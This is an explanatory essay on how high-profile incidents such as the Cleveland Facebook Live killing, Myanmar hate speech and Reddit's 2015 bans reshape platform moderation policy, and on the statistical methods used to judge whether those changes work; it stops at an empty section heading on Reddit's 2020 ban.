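# How high-profile incidents reshape platform safety policy, and whether the changes help

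## What changes when a platform responds to an incident?

Online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and Twitch have rules about what users may post, and staff and software to apply them. Companies revise their rules and enforcement all the time, but some of the best-known revisions followed a single publicised harm, such as the 2019 Christchurch massacre, which the gunman livestreamed, or a teenager's suicide. These revisions are called incident-driven changes. They may come within days, from a company that wants to show it has acted, or years later, when a parliament passes a law.

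Companies call the staff and systems that deal with harmful use "trust and safety." An incident can change a platform's written rules, how it enforces them, the design of its product, or the law, though outsiders tend to speak of "safety policy" as if it were a single document. A company can announce a change to one of these four things without changing the others.

### Rules, enforcement, design and law

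Written rules usually come in two versions. The public version, which many companies call community standards, describes in general terms what users can expect. The internal version, the enforcement guidelines, contains detailed instructions for reviewers. *Policy Development*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), gives the example of a public ban on nudity, for which the guidelines must specify how much of which body part a photograph may show and in what setting.

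*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018), a legal study that draws on interviews with former Facebook and YouTube staff, traces how the platforms' internal rulebooks grew. Facebook's first moderators worked from about a page of things to delete and the maxim "Feel bad? Take it down." This worked while most moderators were young Californians much like the site's users, but stopped working once Facebook had users everywhere and outsourced its reviewing to places such as Hyderabad. Dave Willner, who drafted a rulebook of roughly 15,000 words in 2009, replaced value judgements with features that any reviewer could observe. Under a later test for threats of violence, reviewers removed a post if it specified any three of time, place, method and target.

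Rules of this sort help people who don't know each other reach the same decision, but they give wrong results in borderline cases. A ban on images of female nipples also covers breastfeeding photographs. An exception for breastfeeding then allows fetish images of adults, so the policy team adds another clause, and the rulebook gets longer and harder to learn. TSPA treats most requests for an exception as requests to shift the balance between removing too much and removing too little.

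The internal guidelines also change far more often than the public standards, sometimes in response to a single prominent case. A platform can therefore change what it removes without changing its published rules. Facebook made such changes easier to follow by publishing the detailed guidelines its reviewers use. Potts, speaking for the company, told the US Senate that it did so on 24 April 2018.

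Enforcement is everything a company does to find rule-breaking posts and act on them. People do part of it. *Hard Questions* (Silver, 2018) described Facebook's process, in which software routes each user report to a team of reviewers by language or type of violation. A reviewer decides, and can pass hard cases to specialists.

Software also finds posts without waiting for a report, using two different methods. The first, hash matching, recognises copies. PhotoDNA, which detects known images of child sexual abuse, converts an image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each square. The resulting signature, or hash, persists even if someone alters the image, so a platform can compare each upload with a list of known hashes and block a match before publication. This works only for images that somebody has already found, which Klonick put at around 720,000.

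A classifier is a program trained on examples to estimate how likely new content is to break a rule. The company picks a threshold score above which the software removes a post or sends it to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more harmful posts but also more innocent ones. A video of a murder that happened ten minutes ago has no hash on any list, so unless a classifier detects it, the platform depends on a user to report it.

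Design covers what the product lets people do and what it shows them, including recommendations, default settings, age limits and rules on who may broadcast. Some companies open live streaming only to users with a minimum number of followers or a record of good behaviour. Such a limit can stop harmful content before it is posted, whereas reviewers mostly act afterwards, but it also restricts many people who would never have broken a rule. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry body, counts weighing a feature's risks during product development as part of trust and safety work, though in many companies the people who build a feature and the people who handle the problems it causes are on different teams.

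A company responding to an incident can change its own rules but not the law. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services broad immunity from liability for what their users post. The immunity does not extend to federal criminal law, which covers child abuse imagery, or to copyright. American platforms have decided for themselves whether to allow most other harmful material. Other countries' laws may require more. Holocaust denial is illegal in certain circumstances in Germany and France but legal in many other countries, so a global company has to choose between one rule for everyone and a local exception.

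### Who makes the rules, and who presses for change

When they are not responding to an incident, large platforms make rules slowly and fairly bureaucratically. According to Meta's *How we update the Community Standards* (2024), a Content Policy team drafts the rules, while an Integrity team assesses their likely effects worldwide and builds the technology to enforce them. Proposals go to a standing meeting. Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018) describes how staff first give a "heads up" that they plan to work on an issue, then return with options and a recommendation after consulting people inside and outside the company and analysing the data. Product managers, lawyers, lobbyists and press officers all take part. When the company let a few reporters watch in April 2018, the meeting was held every two weeks and close to 30 employees attended (Fortune, 2018). Google's *Sharing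 our policy* describes a similar process, which ends with staff testing the new policy and checking whether it works.

An incident can compress this process into days. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals, most of whom had been managers or directors at some point. The interviewees described moving from crisis to crisis. One had watched colleagues panic, rush out an answer and then have to reverse it: "Oh, now we have to eat our words and change the decision." Interviews cannot show how often that happens, but these suggest that testing is among the easier steps to skip when a journalist is waiting for a reply.

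Klonick judged that press coverage by itself seldom makes a platform act, but that platforms have responded when users organised around the coverage or a public figure joined in. In September 2016 Facebook removed the photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, first from a Norwegian author's page and then from those of a newspaper editor and Norway's prime minister. The editor protested on his paper's front page, and within hours Facebook promised to rewrite the rule. Moderators had probably already removed the same picture thousands of times when it was posted by people who could not draw that kind of publicity.

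Advertisers can pressure a platform by withholding money, and hosting companies can do so by withholding service. Staff object internally, as Facebook employees did in 2016 when the company left up posts by Donald Trump that broke its hate speech rules. Campaign groups get meetings with policy teams. Regulators can impose penalties and courts can award damages, but officials also just ask platforms to remove content. In the years before 2018, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all agreed to general requests from the United States and the United Nations to take down material related to the Islamic State.

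### The usual sequence

After a serious incident, events tend to follow a recognisable order, although plenty of cases stop partway or skip a step.

1. Someone comes to harm, and a platform has a visible part in it.
2. Journalists report that part, often with a damaging number, such as how long a video stayed up or how many people watched it.
3. The company issues a first statement, usually within a day or two. It condemns what happened, gives a preliminary account and promises a review.
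4. Days or months later the company announces a measure, such as a new rule, more staff or a restriction on a feature.
5. Legislators or regulators act, if they act at all, months or years afterwards.
6. The company or the legislature later revises the measure, by extending it, weakening it or replacing it.

### Facebook Live in 2017

Facebook's live video service shows most of this sequence on a small scale. The company rushed the tool out to users in 2016. CBS News' *Violence on Facebook Live presents censorship dilemma* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* source as saying that Facebook "didn't grasp the gravity of the medium" while planning the tool.

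On Sunday 16 April 2017, a man in Cleveland uploaded a video in which he said he meant to kill someone. Two minutes later he uploaded another, of himself shooting an elderly man, Robert Godwin Sr. He then confessed in a five-minute live stream. Some of the coverage missed that only the confession was live. In Facebook's first statement, *Community Standards and Reporting*, Osofsky gave a timeline and promised to review how users report videos. Fortune's *Facebook to Review Handling of Videos After Cleveland Killing* (2017) dates the announcement to Monday, the day after the murder.

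A father in Thailand then broadcast himself killing his baby daughter, and the video stayed up for more than a day and drew 370,000 views. Soon afterwards, a 49-year-old man shot himself during a live broadcast, which about 1,000 people viewed in the two hours before Facebook removed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook to hire 3,000 extra people to tackle Live crime*. On 3 May, seventeen days after the Cleveland killing and a few hours before Facebook reported its quarterly earnings, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would hire more reviewers. It would add 3,000 over the next year to the 4,500 it already had, according to Fortune's *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017).

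Facebook's plan to hire 3,000 more content reviewers was almost purely a change in enforcement. Cooney (2017) pointed out in *Facebook to hire 3,000 more content reviewers after spate of violent videos* that the written rules already banned images that glorified violence and posts in which people celebrated their own crimes. Zuckerberg also promised simpler reporting tools, a modest design change, but anyone could still go live. Fox Business' *After Posting of Violent Videos, Zuckerberg Says Facebook Will Add Monitors* noted that the plan addressed how long violent videos stayed up but did nothing to keep people from posting them.

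Osofsky's timeline gives some idea of how much the extra staff could achieve even on those terms. The shooting video was visible for two hours and eleven minutes. For the first hour and 48 minutes, by Facebook's initial account, nobody reported it, and no number of people waiting for reports would have made any difference. Once a report arrived, Facebook disabled the account in 23 minutes. The more telling delay concerned the live confession. A user reported that almost as soon as it ended, and nearly two hours passed before the account came down. There, more reviewers, or a better way of putting urgent reports first, might have helped. (Five days after the killing Osofsky added that the company had found further reports, including some about the first video, so the timeline was incomplete. First statements often are.)

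### Three questions about any measure

An announcement like Zuckerberg's leaves open whether the company carried out its measure, whether the measure reduced the harm, and what drawbacks it had. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Facebook kept its hiring promise. Fox Business' *The Worst Job in Technology* reported that it would reach 7,500 reviewers by the end of December 2017, well within the promised year. Silver gave the same figure in July 2018, and by that December about half of a safety and security workforce of more than 30,000 were reviewers. These are the company's own numbers, and they include employees, contractors and the staff of outside firms. The new reviewers handled hate speech, child exploitation and other reported content as well as live video. Users filed more than a million reports a day, which is more than 130 for each of 7,500 reviewers,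 even if none of them took a day off. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* later called even 15,000 reviewers grossly inadequate for the volume of posts.

The evidence on harm is much thinner. Reisinger (2017), in *Facebook Live Has Been Used to Stream Nearly 50 Acts of Violence*, cited a BuzzFeed News count of at least 45 violent acts on the service since December 2015, including nine in April 2017 and three in May. Reisinger suggested that the additional reviewers might already have had an effect. That is very hard to believe, because Zuckerberg had announced the hiring only on 3 May and planned to spread it over a year, and according to Silver's later account, each recruit needed at least 80 hours of instruction before practising on a copy of the system.

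The numbers do not support the idea either. The long-run average was about two violent streams a month, so April was unusually bad and May was ordinary. The *Wall Street Journal*, using its own method, had already found at least 50 such acts by March, more than BuzzFeed found by June, so two careful counts differed by nearly as much as the supposed improvement. Counting violent streams is also the wrong way to judge this policy, because reviewers take videos down after people post them. The relevant figure was the time from posting to removal, or the number of views in between.

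The burden fell first on the reviewers. Newton described a trainee at Facebook's Phoenix site who had to watch a video of a man being stabbed to death and then explain to the class which section of the rules applied. She left the room and cried until she had trouble breathing. Facebook offered counselling and employed four clinical psychologists to design support programmes, but the job still required exposure to such material. Several of the professionals who spoke to Shulruff and Menking said that how well people tolerate it depends on the person and the subject, and one believed that her own experience of mental illness helped her to cope.

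Faster removal also harms other users, because not every video of a killing glorifies it. In July 2016, a witness streamed the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile on Facebook Live. The video disappeared while the stream was still running and returned a few hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch". The footage contributed to protests across the United States. A reviewer under pressure to remove violent videos within minutes could easily have taken it down permanently.

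The last step in the sequence took almost nine years. In March 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI systems (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). It told RTÉ and other outlets that the shift would happen over the next few years. In 2017, software that could recognise violence as it unfolded was a distant hope, and the 3,000 reviewers were partly a substitute for it.

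## Does bad publicity really drive changes in the rules?

Publicity does seem to make platforms change their rules, but the evidence is weaker than the famous cases suggest. Scandals that were followed by a new rule are much easier to count than scandals that changed nothing or rules that a company would have rewritten anyway. Two research teams have tried the fuller count, one for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and the other for Reddit. Both found that criticism and action by the platforms tend to occur together, but neither could rule out other explanations.

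### Shock, outcry and exception

In *Public Platforms* (2016), communication scholars Ananny and Gillespie coined the term "public shock" for an incident that draws enough visible criticism to challenge how a platform works and press its owners to behave differently. The incident may be a storm or an attack unrelated to the platform, something a user posts, or a journalist's discovery about how the service operates. Some shocks lead to a public outcry. If critics push hard enough, the company may make an exception to its normal practice, though many outcries end with an apology.

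Their main example is Uber, which went through the cycle twice, although it is a ride-hailing company and doesn't host users' posts. Uber's software multiplies fares when demand is high. On 29 October 2012 New York shut its subway as Hurricane Sandy approached, and many flooded tunnels stayed closed afterwards. Fares reportedly more than doubled in many cases. Customers complained on Twitter, journalists covered the story, and some critics accused Uber of price gouging, which New York and New Jersey prohibit. Uber first replied that higher fares brought out more drivers, but on 1 November it suspended the higher fares, promised drivers double their normal fee and gave up its own 20% cut. This reportedly cost it $100,000 by the time the offer ended a day later.

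New York's attorney general opened an investigation, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to cap its fares during "abnormal disruptions of the market." Emergency prices had to stay below those of the three most expensive days in the previous two months. Uber applied the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December, when a gunman took hostages in a shop in Sydney, Uber's software raised fares for people fleeing the area to as much as four times the usual level. After another public outcry, Uber removed the surge, offered free rides and refunds, and later apologised.

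Ananny and Gillespie think outcry is a poor way to govern a platform. Critics usually target one company over one incident, even when the same thing could happen elsewhere. Their demands are often vague, and their anger fades once the company responds or the press moves on. The outcry may also act as a "release valve", relieving frustration that might otherwise have built support for regulation.

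The exceptions that companies grant have their own weaknesses. A company largely sets the terms and can quietly withdraw them later. Ananny and Gillespie suspect that Uber studied its past prices and chose a cap that would rarely limit its fares. They offer no direct evidence for this, but the formula is odd enough to make it plausible. When people debate surge pricing during hurricanes, they also take for granted that it is fine on other days. Somebody also has to decide when the exception applies. When a blizzard threatened New York soon after the agreement, Uber said it would use the cap only if New York declared a state of emergency.

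This describes how a shock unfolds when it does produce a response. Ananny and Gillespie argued from cases that had already become notorious, so their examples don't show how often an outcry gets results.

### What political scientists know about disasters

Political scientists have studied a similar problem for longer. In 1984, John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied the aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defined the term more strictly. Under his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms, or threatens to harm, an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

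Congress, for example, had long been deadlocked over oil pollution, but after the *Exxon Valdez* spill it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen or contain the issue afterwards.

Getting onto the agenda doesn't guarantee a change in the rules, however. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, stressed the word "potential" because nobody can know in advance which disasters will have much effect. American school shootings capture enormous attention but seldom change policy. Governments tend to act only after several similar events. Facebook did much the same in 2017, announcing its 3,000 extra reviewers after a series of deaths on video rather than after the first.

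DeLeo and colleagues also warned against treating a new law as proof that a government has learned something. Many laws passed after disasters only give existing institutions more money, without any review of whether those institutions work. Hiring thousands more people to do what reviewers already did looks like the same response from a company.

### Counting rule changes at three platforms

A team of social scientists, most of them at the University of Zurich, tested whether bad press predicts rule changes at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They searched 26 American and British news outlets from 2005 to the start of 2021 and kept 19,560 articles whose headlines named one of the three companies. To judge whether each article criticised the company, they used a program that agreed with human readers about 80% of the time. It classed roughly a third of the articles as negative, and the great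 majority of those were about Facebook. Critical coverage rose from 2018, after newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data.

The team tracked rule changes using archived copies of the companies' public documents. Excluding cosmetic edits, they counted 252 changes between 2007 and early 2021: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube.

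They then linked the two with a survival model, which medical researchers use to estimate how an exposure affects the time until an event such as death. Here the event was a rule change, and the exposure was the negative coverage accumulated since the platform's previous change. Time was also counted from that previous change. The researchers allowed a week's delay because companies need time to respond to an article.

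The main result was a hazard ratio of 1.06, meaning that each extra unit of accumulated criticism was associated with a 6% higher hazard of a rule change. The hazard is the chance that a change will happen in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. If a platform had a 10% chance of changing its rules in a given week, one more unit would raise that to about 10.6%. The increases compound, so twelve more units would roughly double the chance.

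The 6% is an average, because the effect faded over time. It was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous rule change and lasted until about week 32, after which the estimates turned negative and became less certain. These weeks are counted from the last rule change, not from the bad press, so they do not show how long a scandal affects the rules. Profits made no detectable difference. Articles attacking a company's policies and strategy had no stronger effect than negative articles in general.

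Each extra unit of regulatory pressure was associated with a 13% lower hazard of a rule change (hazard ratio 0.87), and a recent change by a competitor was associated with a 32% lower hazard. Both results are surprising, because one would expect companies to tighten their rules when regulators threaten them and to copy their rivals.

These figures are poor evidence that regulators and rivals hold platforms back. The researchers measured regulatory pressure by counting news articles that mentioned regulatory action. Many of those articles were presumably also critical, so the model had to separate two overlapping measures. A company may also wait to see what a law will require before it rewrites its rules. The longer a platform goes without a change, the more time its rivals have to make one, which could by itself produce a negative link. The researchers read the competitor result as a sign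 that platforms were not all reacting to the same new events. That may be right, but the measure is too crude to provide strong evidence for it.

The team acknowledged that an observational study like this cannot establish causation. A massacre or a data leak can produce both bad headlines and a rule change, and the rule might have changed without the headlines. Controlling for total news coverage only partly addresses this.

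The study's larger limitation is that the researchers did not look at the content of the changes, so an edit to a privacy policy counted as much as a ban on filming violence. For YouTube, they tracked only the terms of service and privacy policy, not the community guidelines. They did not track internal enforcement guidelines, staffing or product design for any of the three companies, so Facebook's response to the Cleveland killing, which was mostly hiring, would not count as a policy change. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that platforms under heavy criticism tend to revise their public documents sooner. It does not show whether the revisions had anything to do with the criticism.

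The team also checked whether negative coverage changed in the four weeks after companies revised their rules and found no significant effect. Revising the rules to get better press may therefore not work.

### Reddit's sanctions on toxic communities

Reddit is easier to study in this respect because it consists of thousands of separate communities, called subreddits, which the company can ban or restrict one by one. Its best-known early ban was of r/jailbait, which featured provocative pictures of minors. Reddit had no rule against the subreddit, which had won a vote for best subreddit of 2008. In September 2011 the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper attacked Reddit on air for hosting it. The company banned it the next month but left similar forums alone, including one with nearly the same name.

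Habib and Nithyanand (2021), in *Reddit and the Fourth Estate*, asked whether that case was typical. Between January 2015 and April 2020, Reddit sanctioned 120 communities for breaking its rule against hatred and harassment. The researchers paired each one with a community that was about equally toxic but that Reddit had not sanctioned. They measured toxicity as the share of posts and comments flagged by Perspective, a Google classifier. The average was 24% in both groups. They then scored each community by the share of its press coverage that was negative, adjusted so that one or two articles could not produce a high score. The sanctioned communities averaged 5.6%, compared with 1.9% for the others.

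However, only 43 of the 120 sanctioned communities had received any press attention before Reddit acted. The coverage was also very uneven, with 407 of the 463 negative mentions going to 29 communities, all among the 3,000 most active on the site. Press pressure may explain the sanctions that people remember, but most of the 120 must have had another cause.

Complaints by Reddit users partly explain why the site sanctioned communities. Habib and Nithyanand counted hostile comments about each community elsewhere on Reddit and added them to their model. A community's toxicity then had no detectable effect of its own, because toxic communities drew sanctions through user complaints and press coverage. In the strongest path, toxicity led to users' complaints, then to press coverage, then to a sanction. Complaints on Twitter made no measurable difference. The Reddit findings fit Klonick's view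 that press coverage works best when users organise around it.

Reddit's staff might have acted against some communities even without press coverage. Two communities can have the same share of rude posts but differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and a toxicity score would miss that difference. If one of them is encouraging violence, reporters and staff may both notice. Habib and Nithyanand accepted that they could not make strong causal claims because they could not vary press coverage experimentally.

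They also found that coverage had the unwanted effect of drawing new contributors to many of the communities. Of the 43 that journalists had written about, 28 gained new contributors significantly faster after the first article. The average increase was 439%, though a few extreme cases raise that average. For r/greatawakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, the increase was 4,174%. Some of this growth may have been under way already, since reporters are more likely to notice a community that is growing quickly. The researchers tried to allow for that by comparing each community with its own earlier trend.

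Waiting for press attention did not seem to make Reddit's eventual sanctions less effective. Habib and Nithyanand tracked how often words peculiar to a sanctioned community appeared elsewhere on Reddit. Use of these words rose after the sanction by an average of 321% for communities with earlier press attention and 348% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. By this measure, both kinds of sanction did badly. But the measure is doubtful, because people also use a banned group's vocabulary to discuss or mock it, and because Habib and Nithyanand cite earlier work on two Reddit bans that found a marked fall in abuse. The comparison also leaves out any harm the communities did while Reddit waited.

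### Myanmar and the harms that get no shock

Companies that respond to publicity will neglect harms that get none. Facebook's record in Myanmar is the best-documented example.

In 2012 about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. Then the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, mobile operators let customers use Facebook free of data charges, and for many people Facebook became the only site they used. Some of them used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reported that Facebook had been warned as early as November 2013, when the documentary maker Aela Callan met the company's head of communications and public policy. He put her in touch with a company project to bring the internet to developing countries. In March and May 2015 two other people who knew Myanmar gave talks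 about the danger at Facebook's headquarters, each to about a dozen employees.

Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, or about one reviewer for every 1.8 million users. Contractors in Manila who read only English handled other posts from the country. The company's rules already banned dehumanising speech about ethnic groups, so the failure was in enforcement.

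Facebook had public warnings as well as private ones. In July 2014 a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere and set off riots in Mandalay. Two men died, and the government briefly blocked the site. Facebook promised to speed up the translation of its rules into Burmese, but the translation took another 14 months, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Bans Myanmar Leaders, Admits It Was Too Slow*. United Nations staff got no better response when they reported individual posts. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) describes their reports of posts that called for the killing of a human rights worker.

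In 2017 an army crackdown drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of Myanmar. The pressure on Facebook became public the following March, when a UN investigator said the platform had "turned into a beast." In April, Zuckerberg told American senators the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. In August, Reuters reported finding more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims still on the site, some of them six years old. A day later, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow" (McPherson, 2018, *Facebook says it was 'too slow' to fight hate speech in Myanmar*).

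Later that month, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) noted that Facebook announced new measures on the day the mission reported. Facebook (2018) banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the head of the army, and cited the mission's evidence against them.

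By November Facebook had 99 reviewers who knew the language. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, added that Facebook was finding 63% of the hate speech it acted on there before any user reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. These are the company's own figures, and the percentages cover only posts it acted on. They don't measure how much hate speech remained or whether anyone was safer. The UN mission said that the effect of Facebook posts on real-world violence still needed independent study.

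The timing of Facebook's changes in Myanmar is hard to explain without publicity. People who knew the country had been giving Facebook much the same information for more than four years, during which Facebook hired a few reviewers and translated its rules. Within eight months of the "beast" remark, it had a dedicated team and dozens more reviewers, and had banned the country's most powerful general. Publicity was not the only thing that had changed, since the atrocities had also become far worse by then, but most of the Rohingya had fled well before Facebook acted. By contrast, Facebook announced its extra reviewers seventeen days after the Cleveland killing.

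Birkland's definition helps explain the difference. The Cleveland murder was sudden, and American reporters, politicians and Facebook executives all heard about it at once. In Myanmar the hatred built up over years, in a language that almost nobody at the company could read. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even the COVID-19 pandemic did not fully meet the classic definition of a focusing event, partly because it arrived gradually and experts had expected something like it. Slow harms usually reach the agenda through statistics, but the UN mission complained that Facebook could not supply country-specific figures on hate speech. Ananny and Gillespie pointed out that personalised feeds also make it harder for users to judge how common a problem is, because they cannot see what other people are seeing. Distance probably matters too. The Zurich team studied only American and British news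 outlets, and cautioned that platforms might care less about bad press in smaller markets.

Publicity can also mislead in the other direction, when repeated coverage makes a rare danger seem common. This is called an availability cascade.

Some of Facebook's own employees thought the company was organised to respond to disasters rather than prevent them. New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023) describes an exchange in the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. The chief technology officer had asked staff what was slowing them down. One employee replied that something always had to fail, often spectacularly, before anyone would fix it, because "we reward heroes more than we reward the people who prevent" such failures. Nearly 900 colleagues "liked" the comment. The question was about work at the company in general, so the reply was not specifically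 about safety, and the likes do not show what employees as a whole thought. But other employees in the documents made similar complaints. Several blamed the company's preference for results it could measure, which puts safety work at a disadvantage because prevented harms, such as riots, are hard to count.

Three years after Facebook apologised over Myanmar, most of its safety systems were much less effective outside the United States, according to a 2021 slideshow in the same documents. The reasons included too few human reviewers and a lack of classifiers for languages other than English. The documents still listed Myanmar as a high-risk country, along with Ethiopia.

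## How can anyone tell whether a change helped?

Companies tend to announce safety measures after an unusually bad spell, and bad spells usually end on their own, so a fall in harm after the announcement is weak evidence that the measure worked. To tell whether it did, researchers have to estimate how much harm there would have been without it, usually by looking at similar people or communities that the change did not affect.

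Researchers have evaluated bans more often than other changes, partly because for years anyone could download nearly everything posted on Reddit. The better studies give fairly good evidence that a ban reduces abuse on the platform that imposes it and shrinks the audience of the people it targets. There is hardly any evidence on whether bans reduce violence.

### Bad years and quiet years

Suppose that livestreamed attacks average four a year worldwide (an invented figure, to keep the arithmetic simple). If attacks occur independently and the underlying rate stays constant, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. When the average is λ, the chance of exactly k events is

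P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. For an average of four, e^(−4) is about 0.0183, which gives:

| Attacks in the year | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 0.0183 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4 × 0.0183 | 7.3% |
| 2 | (4 × 4 ÷ 2) × 0.0183 | 14.7% |
| 2 or fewer | sum of the above | about 24% |

If attacks average four a year, roughly one year in four will have two or fewer, even if nothing has changed. A company that restricted live streaming in January and counted two attacks by December would therefore have almost no evidence about whether the restriction helped.

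Chance can also hide a success. If the restriction had cut the average to two attacks a year, there would still be a 14% chance of four or more in the following year, and critics would reasonably say that nothing had improved. Waiting longer helps, but slowly. If the average stayed at four a year, the chance of seeing half the usual number or fewer would still be 10% over two years. It would drop below 5% only after three years, and by then the company will have changed many other things.

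Copycats also make real attacks cluster more than the formula assumes, so very bad years and very quiet years are both more common, and 24% is probably an underestimate.

The timing of incident-driven changes makes this worse, because companies act after bad years rather than in randomly chosen ones. If attacks average four a year, a year with eight or more occurs about once in twenty years. Suppose the outcry after such a year produces a new rule. Even if the rule is useless, there is a 95% chance that the next year will have fewer than eight attacks. The expected number is still four, so a useless rule will on average appear to have halved the problem. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually partly luck, and the luck seldom repeats. The drop in violent Facebook Live streams after April 2017 looks very much like an example.

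### Other explanations for a fall

Sometimes a fall that follows a policy change is too large to be luck but has another cause. On 10 June 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a subreddit with more than 150,000 subscribers that ridiculed overweight people. On 2 July Reddit fired a popular employee, and moderators shut 2,278 subreddits in protest. Members of r/fatpeoplehate who stayed on Reddit posted less in the months after the ban, but *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) found that similar users who had never posted there cut back by about as much. This suggests that the drop came from the July dispute rather than the ban.

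After a major incident, several changes usually happen at once. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. Within days, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended his accounts and removed many other accounts or posts, and within two weeks he had left office. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these events.

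Harmful activity can also move elsewhere, which researchers call displacement. Many people whose forums Reddit closed in 2015 went to Voat, a lookalike site with very little moderation. So many arrived that they crashed its servers, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). Anyone looking only at Reddit's figures would count those departures as an improvement.

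Another problem with companies' own figures is that they often count removals. The number of posts a company removes may rise because its reviewers have improved, it has widened a rule, or users are posting more harmful material. The count also leaves out how many people saw each post before it was removed.

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effect of post removals on Facebook around the Capitol riot. They used data on 2,551 American news publishers and commentators, collected daily from before the riot until mid-January 2021. They used surviving posts from the same page to estimate how many likes, shares and comments each post that disappeared would have drawn had it stayed up. When they tested the method on 10,000 surviving posts, its estimated totals were within 5% of the actual totals.

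In the three weeks to 3 January, 183 posts a day disappeared, half of them within about 21 hours. Facebook posts attract 90% of their engagement in the first 30 hours, so the removals prevented only 21% of the engagement the posts would have received. On 11 January Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of those who falsely claimed that Trump had won. Over the next four days removals tripled to 575 a day. Nearly half of these posts had already been up for more than 30 hours, and deleting them prevented an estimated 0.6% of their engagement, although each added as much to the count of removals as a post deleted in its first hour.

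Speed matters most for a small number of posts. Of the 3,843 posts Facebook removed in the three-week period, 61 had gone viral. These accounted for 45% of the engagement, and Facebook took longer to remove them than the rest.

These results probably make Facebook look worse than it was overall. Goldstein and colleagues could not see posts that Facebook's software blocked before publication, and a company has reason to be careful about deleting news. They also had to infer that Facebook, rather than the publishers, had deleted most of the posts. One charity told them it routinely took down its own notices about missing children once the child was found. Still, the share of a post's likely audience that never saw it is a much better measure than the number of posts removed, and Facebook could calculate it more accurately than outsiders can.

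### Reddit's bans of 2015

Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's bans of r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, a racist subreddit with more than 20,000 subscribers. Reddit left r/CoonTown open in June but banned it later that summer, after criticism in the press.

The researchers mainly used a matched comparison, pairing each member of a banned forum with a user who had never posted there but frequented some of the same other subreddits. The paired accounts were also similar in age, number of posts and score from other users' votes. To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to pick out the 100 terms most distinctive of each forum, then kept only those that people on Reddit used mainly as hate speech. This left 18 terms for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

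They then compared the change among members with the change among their matches, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as the July protest, cancels out. Before the ban, members of r/CoonTown used about four more of the listed words per thousand than their matches did. Afterwards they used 0.8 more, so the gap shrank by 81%. For r/fatpeoplehate it shrank by 91%. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation many times, pretending that Reddit had banned other, randomly chosen subreddits. Very few of these imaginary bans produced as large a drop.

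About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate members also stopped posting on the site, compared with 10% of their matches. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The people who stayed might have taken their abuse to other parts of Reddit. The researchers identified 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate members had at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members had. They could not find enough matching subreddits for comparison, so they used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the data from before a change and tests whether later figures depart from it. They found no significant increase in hate words from either the newcomers or the existing users. Reddit had quickly closed copycat forums such as r/fatpeoplehate2, and volunteer moderators may have restrained the newcomers, though the evidence for that is anecdotal.

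The falls of 81% and 91% exaggerate how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* (2026) that the figures from before the ban include posts in the banned forums. Members could no longer post there after the ban, so part of the fall was automatic. A member who had been abusive in r/fatpeoplehate and polite everywhere else would appear to have reformed. The word lists add to the problem because they came from the same forums. Abuse on Reddit did fall, but these figures cannot show how much of the reduction came from people behaving better.

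### The larger ban of 2020

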